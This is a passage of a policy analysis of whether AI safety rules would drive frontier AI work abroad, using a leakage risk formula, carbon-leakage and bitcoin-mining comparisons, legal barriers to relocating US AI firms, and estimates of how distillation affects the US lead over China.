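Each unit of covered work then carries a risk of (1 − *l*)(1 − *r*) from the part that stays and *lk* from the part that leaks. Total risk falls by:

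*s* × (1 − (1 − *l*)(1 − *r*) − *lk*)

Suppose a rule covers 80 per cent of frontier AI work. In response, 20 per cent of the covered work moves outside the rule's reach and becomes one and a half times as risky as before, while the rule halves the risk of the work that stays. If the covered work originally carried a risk of 1, the work that stays now carries 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the work that moves carries 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Together they carry 0.7, a fall of 30 per cent. Since the rule covers 80 per cent of all frontier work, total risk falls by 24 per cent.

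If the same rule covers only 10 per cent of frontier work, total risk falls by 3 per cent. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how concentrated frontier work is in the countries that adopt the rule. The United States is close to the first case and China to the second, judging by their shares of the world's AI compute. The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | *s* | *r* | *l* | *k* | Change in total risk |
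|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large share of frontier work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Falls 24% |
| Small share | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Falls 3% |
| Leaked work no riskier than before | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | Falls 32% |
| Leaked work three times as risky | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | None |
| Most of the work leaks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Rises 8% |

The expression in the outer brackets simplifies to *r* − *l*(*k* − 1 + *r*), so the rule breaks even when leakage equals *r*/(*k* − 1 + *r*). A rule that halves risk breaks even at 50 per cent leakage if leaked work becomes one and a half times as risky, and at 20 per cent if it becomes three times as risky. If leaked work is no riskier than before, the rule helps unless all the work leaks.

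A rule that prevents more harm can still lower total risk at higher rates of leakage. When leaked work is twice as risky, a rule that removes all the danger at home breaks even at 50 per cent leakage, while one that halves the danger breaks even at 33 per cent. But stricter rules may give companies more reason to leave, so lawmakers can't assume that *l* will stay the same when they raise *r*.

The share *s* doesn't appear in the break-even condition, so in this model a rule's coverage determines the size of its effect but not whether it helps or harms. In practice, wide coverage probably also reduces leakage, because it leaves fewer places for the work to go.

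If dangerous projects are the most likely to leave, leaked work will look much riskier than the average project, but part of that risk existed before the move. Only the increase caused by the move counts against the rule, so *k* should reflect only that increase. In that case *l* should measure the share of the risk that leaves, which may be larger than the share of projects.

The formula also assumes that the rule has no effect on work that was never under it. Suppose that copied safety methods make that work 10 per cent less risky. The rule with 80 per cent coverage then cuts total risk by 26 per cent instead of 24. The rule with 10 per cent coverage cuts it by 12 per cent instead of 3, so most of its benefit comes from being copied. Rivals could also react by taking more risks. If this made the same work 10 per cent more dangerous, the rule with 10 per cent coverage would raise total risk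 by 6 per cent, while the rule with 80 per cent coverage would still lower it by 22 per cent.

### Is one reckless builder enough?

These percentages matter even if, as CeSIA objects, a careless developer anywhere can endanger everyone, because the number of careful developers affects the chance of a disaster.

Suppose one AI builder has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and another, independently, has a 5 per cent chance. The chance that neither causes one is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, so the total risk is 14.5 per cent. If a rule that applies only to the first builder halves its risk to 5 per cent, the chance that neither causes a disaster rises to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent. The total risk falls to 9.75 per cent, a reduction of about a third.

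The objection does show that even a perfect rule for the first builder would leave the second builder's 5 per cent risk. This is close to Lifland's reason for thinking that a domestic slowdown can't make the risk very small. The objection also becomes decisive if the second builder is reckless enough. If the second builder had a 90 per cent chance of causing disaster, halving the first builder's risk would only lower the total from 91 to 90.5 per cent.

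Real builders use similar methods and could make the same mistakes, so their risks may not be independent. If the second builder fails only where the first would also have failed, the total risk is 10 per cent. If the rule then halves the first builder's risk by preventing mistakes that only the first would make, the total falls to 5 per cent. If it instead prevents the shared mistakes, but only at the first builder, the total remains 10 per cent because the second still makes them. In that case, publishing the way to prevent them would help a great deal, provided the second builder adopted it.

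The rule could also prompt the second builder to hurry to take advantage of the first one's delay. If that doubled the second builder's risk to 10 per cent, the total risk would be back at 14.5 per cent.

The calculation applies less well to misuse than to accidents. An attacker who can't get help from a well-protected model may turn to an unprotected one that is nearly as good. Stronger safeguards on the protected model then prevent only attacks that the unprotected model isn't capable enough to help with, or attacks by people who don't know how to use the unprotected model.

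A rule may also postpone a disaster without preventing it. Suppose the risk of disaster is 14.5 per cent every year without the rule and 9.75 per cent with it. The chance of at least one disaster would then be about 79 per cent without the rule and 64 per cent with it over ten years, and about 99 per cent and 95 per cent over 30 years. If the yearly risk never falls, the rule mainly delays disaster, and its long-term value depends on whether researchers and governments use the extra time to make all builders safer.

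### How well does carbon leakage predict AI leakage?

Climate policy is the best-studied parallel. A country that limits emissions may drive steel or cement production to countries that do not. Carbon leakage is the change in emissions that a country's or region's climate policy causes elsewhere. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) calculates the leakage rate by dividing the change in emissions in the rest of the world by the reduction in the countries with the policy. At a rate of 30 per cent, emissions elsewhere rise by 30 tonnes for every 100 tonnes that those countries cut.

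A carbon leakage rate is the increase in harm elsewhere divided by the reduction at home, whereas *l* in the formula above is the share of activity that leaks. In the first worked example, 20 per cent of the work leaked. For each unit of covered work, risk fell by 0.6 at home and rose by 0.3 elsewhere, so the leakage rate by the carbon definition would be 50 per cent. Under that definition, a policy always breaks even at 100 per cent.

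*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes in which a government caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits. In 25 studies that used economic models to forecast leakage, rates ranged from −8.25 to 90 per cent, with a mean of about 27 per cent. At the mean, almost three-quarters of the domestic cut would remain after subtracting the rise in emissions elsewhere. A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fall too, for instance because cleaner technology spreads. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies also reduced emissions at facilities that the local schemes did not cover.

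Forecast leakage is lower when more countries take part. Covering another 10 per cent of global emissions lowered the estimated rate by almost five percentage points. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage caused by lost competitiveness fell from 28 per cent to 3 per cent when China joined the European Union's effort. For AI, this suggests that adding one important country could reduce leakage more than adding many small ones.

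Empirical studies have mostly found less leakage through trade than the models predict. Chen and colleagues combined 13 estimates from three studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) used a broader measure, comparing the emissions countries produce with the emissions behind what they consume. They found no evidence that national climate laws had increased international leakage over two decades, and thought the long-run rate in rich countries might be negative.

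Investment is the main exception. Four studies of European and Chinese schemes showed that companies directed significantly more investment to places without carbon pricing. The Chinese pilot schemes had this effect even though their average price was only about $5 a tonne. Many forecasting models would not have predicted this shift because they assume that capital stays where it is.

These measurements have their own problems. Most of the European trade studies cover years when the most exposed industries received free permits, so companies may have stayed because the rules cost them little. Carbon prices have also varied too little for researchers to learn much from them, so *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) studied changes in energy prices instead. Caron (2022) concluded that the literature had not settled how large leakage is likely to be. Climate research therefore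 gives little reason to assume that leakage will wipe out a rule's benefits, but it doesn't provide an estimate of leakage that anyone could safely use for AI.

Some lessons about designing climate policy do apply to AI rules. A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the emissions from making their goods, much as a market-access rule makes foreign AI companies meet domestic standards. Chen and colleagues found that such charges lowered forecast leakage by about eight percentage points but did not eliminate it. They also cite two studies in which schemes that covered only some companies shifted resources to exempt companies that polluted more. AI laws that apply only above a certain revenue or amount of compute could likewise favour less careful small developers.

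Leakage could be higher or lower in AI than in heavy industry. Cement is expensive to ship, while people can use an AI model from another continent at almost no extra cost. AI is more like electricity in this respect, and in models of California's carbon market, leakage through the power trade exceeds 40 per cent. But frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers, whereas cement makers can find limestone in many countries. Judging whether AI companies would move therefore requires evidence specific to AI.

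The industry is also growing so fast that new data centres soon make up most of its capacity. Leakage through investment could therefore matter more for AI than for steel, even if no existing laboratory moves. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a decision by one of them could change a whole country's leakage rate, whereas climate economists can average over thousands of factories.

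The harm from AI also differs from the harm from carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and a 10 per cent cut in emissions helps even if the other 90 per cent continues. An AI disaster might be a single event that partial safety measures either prevent or fail to prevent. Frontier AI work that moves abroad could also help another country catch up, whereas emitting more carbon gives a country no technological lead over its rivals.

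## Would AI companies move abroad to escape regulation?

American frontier developers probably won't move their whole operations abroad to escape regulation. They are more likely to keep products out of countries whose rules they dislike, or to put more of their new data centres elsewhere. Companies and politicians call all three "leaving", but which rules a company escapes depends on what it moves and what each rule applies to.

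### Four ways to leave

| What moves | Rules the company can escape | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Duties that fall only on companies based in the country | Market-access rules, and rules on data centres and staff left behind |
| Data centres | Permits, reporting duties and other rules about sites in the country | Duties on the developer itself, and market-access rules |
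| Researchers | Limits on research done in the country | Duties on the developer's work worldwide, and market-access rules |
| A product, withdrawn from sale | Market-access rules | Rules on building and testing models where the company works |

Moving headquarters does little to help a company escape a market-access rule like the EU's AI Act. A French developer that moved to Dubai but kept its French customers would have the same duties as before.

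Moving data centres or researchers works better, but only against some rules. If a law requires safety tests for models trained in the United States, a company can train in Canada. If the law instead requires tests of every model an American company trains, using Canadian servers doesn't help. Researchers could then avoid the rule only by leaving for a foreign company.

A company's surest way to avoid a market-access rule is to withdraw its product from the country, but the company continues developing AI where it did before. The country loses the product and its influence over the developer, and its people are still exposed to any accident that crosses borders.

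A company may also find it cheaper to stay and look for gaps in the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* suggests, for example, that a company could have a person review an AI system's advice, then argue that the system isn't autonomous and falls outside the EU AI Act. The paper reports little evidence of such tactics so far, because the Act is new. It cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems, or adds up to 17 per cent to development costs. The first amount is small for a frontier developer, but 17 per cent of a $500 million project is $85 million. Both are upper estimates for AI projects in general, so neither is a good guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

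### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a company trying to escape the US government's reach would have to move abroad with its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its models' weights. Renting American servers from abroad would not be enough, because the government could still enforce restrictions through the cloud provider.

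The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting sensitive goods, cover AI chips, and the president can change what they cover without asking Congress. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner never sells it. A company that left its chips behind would struggle to replace them, because the US government could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any chip manufacturer that supplied it.

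The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A relocation would almost certainly involve such transactions, even if no chips moved. Executives who defied a block could go to prison. A court has ruled against President Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, but Redwood Research argues that the tariff case was different because tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a transaction is an outright restriction.

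It is hard to imagine an AI company moving abroad in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. Any cloud company, bank or shipping company that helped would also be breaking the law.

The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The company would also lose its American investors, and every international bank that wanted to keep doing business in America would have to avoid it. Redwood Research concludes that the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

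Redwood Research also expects a departure to provoke a fierce political reaction, as if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada. There is some evidence of how the government treats AI companies that defy it. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models, Trump announced that the Defense Department would stop working with the company. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) saw this as a sign of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. If departure is this difficult, companies can't credibly threaten to leave when Congress considers a law they dislike.

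### Gradual moves and foreign data centres

Readers raised several objections when *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that US export rules don't seem to cover model weights. If so, the claim that a company couldn't legally take its weights abroad depends on the president acting first. Another wrote that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. The company would still depend on the US government, but it would escape any rule that applied only to companies headquartered in the US.

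The government may also be unwilling to use its powers to stop a company from leaving. Congress or a state would pass the safety law, but the president would decide whether to use those powers, and a president who thought the law was a mistake might let the company leave. The administration has already allowed sales of advanced chips to China, despite opposition in both parties. Redwood Research replies that chip sales keep profits and jobs in America and that a president can stop them later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. This is a good reason to expect the government to block a sudden departure, but a weaker reason to expect it to block a slow one.

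Some gradual movement already happens without objection. The French developer Mistral, for instance, has hired many former Meta and Google DeepMind employees. Redwood Research accepts that staff can leave, but argues that they can't take enough chips, money or intellectual property with them to matter. It also expects a backlash if a company gradually moved its employees and data centres abroad.

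But the US government has been encouraging the construction of data centres abroad. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, describes agreements that the Trump administration announced in May 2025. One involved a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the United Arab Emirates. Another included more than $80 billion of AI investment between American and Saudi companies. The administration also dropped its predecessor's rules, which capped chip exports to most countries and would have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States.

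These are large numbers even for a frontier developer. If each chip did the work of two H100s, the Emirates would receive the equivalent of a million H100s a year. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. But the agreements were still plans when CNAS described them, and some of the chips would serve customers rather than train new models.

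AI companies seem to build abroad mainly to get energy, not to escape safety regulation. CNAS notes that permitting rules and power shortages limit construction in the United States, while several undemocratic countries have money, spare energy and flexible rules. A company might expand in the Gulf for electricity and then also be able to train models there if American rules become stricter. One LessWrong reader argued that over two years or more, where companies install new chips matters more than where today's chips are. Studies of climate policy give this concern some support, since they found clearer effects on new investment than on trade.

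The United States would still have some control over these sites, because they use American chips and need more every year. CNAS wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to give other partners, such as India, less powerful computing. It recommends security conditions for the Gulf projects so that those countries don't overtake America. Lawmakers could also apply safety rules to the developer wherever it trains its models, so foreign data centres weaken rules about sites more than rules about companies.

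### Past threats to leave

In the best-known threat to leave, Sam Altman said on Wednesday 24 May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. European politicians reacted angrily, and Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, said that the rules "cannot be bargained", as ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) reported. On Friday Altman wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). In The Decoder's view (2023), OpenAI had never intended to leave such a large market to Google.

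The Act came into force in August 2024, and OpenAI still sells ChatGPT in the EU. But Altman had also said he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back", so his decision to stay doesn't prove that OpenAI would have accepted the draft he criticized.

Opponents of California's S.B. 1047 gave similar warnings in 2024. The venture capital firm a16z said that the bill would discourage AI investment and expansion in the state, according to Fortune (2024). In a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, OpenAI (2024) said that it would drive "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Wiener replied, in a press release reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that the bill applied to companies doing business in California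 wherever they had their headquarters, so incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and been wrong.

Nobody could test the prediction about S.B. 1047 because the governor vetoed the bill. Even if OpenAI was right, engineers who left California for Texas would have remained in the United States. OpenAI said in the same letter that it wanted federal regulation of frontier models, so it was not threatening to leave the country.

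California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls them the three strongest in the country. No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters abroad in response. This is only weak evidence of how companies would respond to stricter laws, because these laws are new and require much less than S.B. 1047 would have. It is also weak evidence of where companies have decided to build their next data centres.

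The closest recent case to a relocation arose from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, not from safety laws. *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*, in National Technology News, reports that British officials prepared proposals to attract the company, ranging from a larger London office to a listing on both the British and American stock markets. Neither would have moved Anthropic's headquarters or its models out of the United States, even though the company had an unusually strong reason to consider moving them.

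Companies have been much readier to withhold products than to relocate. Meta and Apple delayed or avoided releasing some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, according to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study competition between regulators. Europeans had to wait for the products, but development didn't move.

### Smaller markets and competition between regulators

A small country has more reason to worry that developers will withdraw, because they earn less there. Suppose a country's special rules cost a developer $50 million a year. The developer will stay if it makes $200 million a year there, but not if it makes $30 million. If the rules match what the developer already does elsewhere, they add almost no cost and give it no reason to leave in either case.

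*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) applies this reasoning to the United Kingdom. It warns that companies may leave the British market if the government asks for more than they already do, and it considers a "Brussels Effect" more likely than a London one. It still supports a British regulator for frontier AI. It proposes requiring safety, protection against model theft and transparency, while building on EU rules and commitments that companies have already made. It expects this approach to set a high standard without driving innovation offshore. The approach would also limit how much a British law could change on its own, since most of the requirements would already be familiar to companies.

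The UK could lose AI development as well as products, because Google DeepMind is based in London. Google could give more of its frontier work to its American staff without announcing a relocation. A small country with no frontier developer doesn't have this problem, but it has little influence over how companies build their models.

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or enforces the rules more aggressively, for example by applying them to conduct abroad. Companies may then leave the market. The country can end up with no regulation, general compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or fewer companies.

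Governments also compete with each other for investment and influence, which can lead to four outcomes for the world:

- Many countries keep their own rules and accept some regulatory arbitrage, so that companies can still operate across borders.
- Governments harmonise their rules because the differences have become too expensive, as competition authorities partly did for reviews of large mergers.
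- One powerful market sets the standard for everyone, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.
- Countries insist on separate regimes whatever the cost, and companies must make different products for each or abandon some markets.

Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to the last of these, with cooperation only where it brings clear economic benefits. Their article *AI regulation* (2025) explains that governments face a tradeoff between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies exploit any loopholes a government tolerates, but closing every loophole may force them to build a separate product or leave.

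They also describe Trump's January 2025 order, which revoked earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States from stricter countries. If the United States later adopted strict rules, its developers would have to find another country with comparable chips, money and customers. One LessWrong reader thought there was nowhere to go, because any country rich enough to host a frontier developer was the United States, China or part of the EU, or depended on one of them. Others suggested Canada or Saudi Arabia.

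Companies can weaken a law by threatening to leave, even if none of them moves. Lancieri and colleagues stress regulatory capture, in which companies get regulators to serve their interests over the public's. They think Mistral partly achieved this with the EU's AI rules, and that technology companies did so with Ireland's privacy regulator. Legislators who overestimate the risk of relocation may therefore make more concessions than they need to.

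The model leaves out how likely each outcome is, and it fits consumer protection better than catastrophic risk. Lancieri and colleagues write that a company's withdrawal protects the country's citizens but deprives them of the company's technology. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but withdrawal wouldn't stop someone abroad from using an AI model to attack the country's power grid.

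### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Data on bitcoin mining show computing work moving after a ban. Miners earn new coins by running specialised machines that process bitcoin transactions. China still had the largest share of the world's mining when its government banned it in June 2021.

| Share of world bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
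| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

The earlier figures come from *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), and the later ones from *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). China's share had fallen a long way before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole shift. But the ban did immediately and sharply reduce the network's total computing power, which dropped to 57 exahashes per second in late June 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion of the calculations that miners perform). By 21 December it was back to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

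In the leakage formula, *l* was close to 1 for whatever mining actually stopped in China, since miners elsewhere replaced nearly all of it within six months. Bitcoin's network pays out new coins at a roughly fixed rate, so when some miners stop, the others earn more and have a reason to expand. The Cambridge Centre cites research suggesting that the ban also made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, which would mean that the work became more harmful (a *k* above 1).

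The ban was also less effective inside China than it first appeared. Reported Chinese mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 per cent of the world total in September. The miners used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. The Cambridge Centre doubts that they could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many never stopped and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location until they felt safer. If so, some of the computing power recorded in other countries that August was really in China.

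Miners chose locations for more than weak rules. The United States gained the most mining, probably because of cheap electricity, available sites and favourable state laws. Kazakhstan's share rose quickly, then fell after power cuts, and its government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. A government that welcomes computing driven out of another country may change its mind when the local problems become clear.

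Frontier AI would be much harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines can work almost anywhere with cheap power, and miners needed no customers and few staff. Chinese miners already moved many of their machines between provinces each year to follow seasonal hydroelectricity. A frontier developer needs enormous connected clusters, hundreds of specialists, a steady supply of new chips and paying customers. China was also trying to get rid of its miners, whereas the US government wants to keep its AI companies and has legal means to stop their chips from leaving. Finally, China's ban left miners no way to keep operating legally there, while most proposed AI rules allow the work to continue if the company takes precautions.

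In AI, competitors replacing regulated developers may be a bigger problem than those developers moving abroad, because a competitor that won a regulated developer's customers could afford more chips and researchers without relocating anything.

The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need sites that draw as much power as a city. Smaller projects could copy the Chinese miners by splitting work between sites or renting computing power through intermediaries. To measure leakage, a government would therefore need to check electricity use, chip sales and the identity of cloud customers, especially in the first months after a rule took effect, since the bitcoin location data were least reliable just after China's ban.

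## If the United States slowed down, would China take the lead?

A moderate American slowdown would probably shrink the US lead over China but not end it, because Chinese developers owe a good part of their progress to American models and chips. A slowdown of many years would erase any lead the United States could plausibly have. For slowdowns in between, the answer depends on how fast Chinese AI would improve with fewer new American models to learn from.

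### The argument against slowing down

The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that "every month counts" because the US was only six to nine months ahead of China (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) found that specialists disagreed more about how quickly China was catching up than about whether it was.

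After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they build, but also thought staying ahead was important. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported both remarks, citing Reuters, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Trump made a similar point when he said "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

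The strongest version of the argument is about safety as well as power. China hasn't agreed to slow down. If the US slows down alone for longer than its lead lasts, the most capable models will come from companies that answer to an authoritarian government and never adopted the American precautions. The world would still face the risks that Americans had slowed down to avoid. Anthropic describes a possible scenario for 2028 in which authoritarian governments shape the norms for AI and use the best models for automated repression. If AI systems are doing much of the work of improving AI by then, other countries may be unable to catch up with the leader.

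Amodei accepts part of this. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more. He therefore wants to slow down within that limit, whereas Johnson treats any moratorium as a defeat. But Amodei also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, which is longer than the average lead of seven months that Epoch AI estimates. By his own reasoning, Chinese projects would pull ahead during a slowdown that long unless China slowed down too.

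### How fast following works

Fast following is progress that is easier because others went first. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind and keeps up with much less effort. Hindustan Times compares the follower to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it.

Distillation is the best-known kind. Developers usually begin training a language model by having it imitate text from the internet. In distillation, they have it imitate the output of a stronger model, which contains the skills and reasoning they want. American companies at the frontier have no stronger model to imitate, so they increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to reach a goal, such as solving a difficult maths problem. Hindustan Times reports that this and related techniques now take more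 than half of American companies' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit without paying for the computing used in all the failed attempts.

The method can work very well. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But because DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, the experiment doesn't measure how much Chinese companies gain from American models.

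There is evidence that Chinese companies try hard to gain from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Much of this activity involved agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own. According to ChinaTalk, one company's coding campaign made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic had disclosed in February. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding. Distillation would explain that pattern, but Chinese companies may also work hardest on coding because customers pay for it.

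Followers save money in other ways too. They can adopt efficient methods that an American laboratory has already shown to work. They can also wait a few months to buy specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks for training models), when sellers no longer charge a premium. Researchers read each other's blog posts, and spies may steal trade secrets or a model's weights.

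tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, sort all this into two groups. China's homegrown capabilities come from its own compute, talent and data. Its US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from America, and the help that Chinese developers get from American models in their daily work. Today's gap reflects both groups together. To predict what a slowdown would do, one has to know how much of the second group would dry up.

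Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes a related distinction between catching up with richer rivals and overtaking them. A laboratory short of compute can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or train on their models' output (distillation). Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking, though catching up by copying could make a later leap easier. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one. Distillation seems to meet this condition, since the leader has no better model to copy. In *America First*, a blogger at mtslive concludes that if Chinese laboratories do depend on frontier models, they may be racing to keep up without being able to take the lead when American progress slows.

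How much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation is open to dispute. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". Distillation can bring huge gains where a laboratory has no training process of its own, but most of it is routine work, such as using another model to clean up existing data. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot told Chinese media Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation was responsible.

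### How many months is distillation worth?

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves the lead that American laboratories should get from having more compute. The top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the institute estimates that this should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

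The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured gap, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm either of the two numbers behind it. The remainder would be about the same if the compute advantage were worth 18 months and distillation 11. The distillation figure is the weaker one because the institute had to calibrate it against scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

Other estimates fall in a similar range but vary a good deal, according to ChinaTalk. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The newspaper put the present gap at three to six months, so it could grow to somewhat under six to 12 months. ChinaTalk suspects that fast following as a whole saves China more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it, and estimates that China would be 13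 to 14 months behind without fast following.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies are instead keeping up by using their chips better. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find efficient methods at least as fast, and American companies can also use Chinese researchers' breakthroughs.

### What would halving American compute do to the lead?

The institute's figures allow a rough calculation. What follows is arithmetic on those figures, not a forecast.

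If a 16-to-one compute advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth 3.25 months. Halving American compute would remove one doubling, leaving an eight-to-one advantage worth 9.75 months, before accounting for any fast following.

The remaining US lead depends on how much time distillation helps China recover when the gap is smaller. If distillation still recovers 6.5 months, the United States keeps a lead of 3.25 months. If it recovers half of the gap that would exist without distillation, the lead is about 4.9 months.

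| Cut in American compute | US-to-China ratio | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| One quarter | 12 to 1 | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| One half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

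The assumption of fixed recovery becomes implausible for deep cuts. If the American advantage were only two to one, it would imply that Chinese models were more than three months ahead of the American models they were copying. A follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so assuming that it recovers half is probably more accurate when the gap is small.

The calculation assumes that doubling compute changes the lead by the same number of months at any scale, that Chinese compute stays the same, and that nothing else about either country changes. It also gives the eventual lead, after the limit has had its full effect. Existing American models wouldn't get worse when a limit took effect, so the lead would shrink over months. American companies could reduce the effect by dropping their least useful experiments first. But China will go on adding chips, and each doubling of its compute would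 shorten the American lead by another 3.25 months.

Halving the United States' compute advantage would shorten its lead by the same 3.25 months, before accounting for distillation, whether the advantage starts at 16 to one or five to one. The disagreement over compute ratios therefore affects the size of the lead more than the time lost to a cut. The number of months each doubling is worth matters more. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper end, a halving would remove about twice as many months, although the lead without distillation would also be longer.

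### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government or the companies themselves restrict the inputs to AI development, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose much of its lead in this case, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than one might expect. China is also already short of chips.

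It is harder to estimate how many months a limit on automated research would take off the lead, but Lifland's median forecasts for Amodei's proposed waiting period give some idea. Even if China didn't slow down at all, the two-month delay to AI taking over all AI research would shorten a seven-month lead to five months at that point. The longer delay to AI doing nearly all office work would leave a lead of two to three and a half months. The forecast ranges were very wide, so a rule could shorten the lead by much more than the medians suggest.

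To slow the United States, a limit would also have to bind all the American companies near the frontier, because the country's lead is that of whichever company is in front. A limit on one company would mostly help its American competitors, and China could go on learning from them.

### Delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American laboratories keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would be learning from older models. If distillation and similar techniques give China about six months, and American companies hold every model for an extra six months, China loses roughly six months of new models to learn from.

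China may not fall back by the full six months. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies' best unreleased models are two months ahead of their public ones. If that is right, and Chinese models are seven months behind the public American ones, China is nine months behind in total. The following table shows, again as arithmetic, what an extra six-month delay would do.

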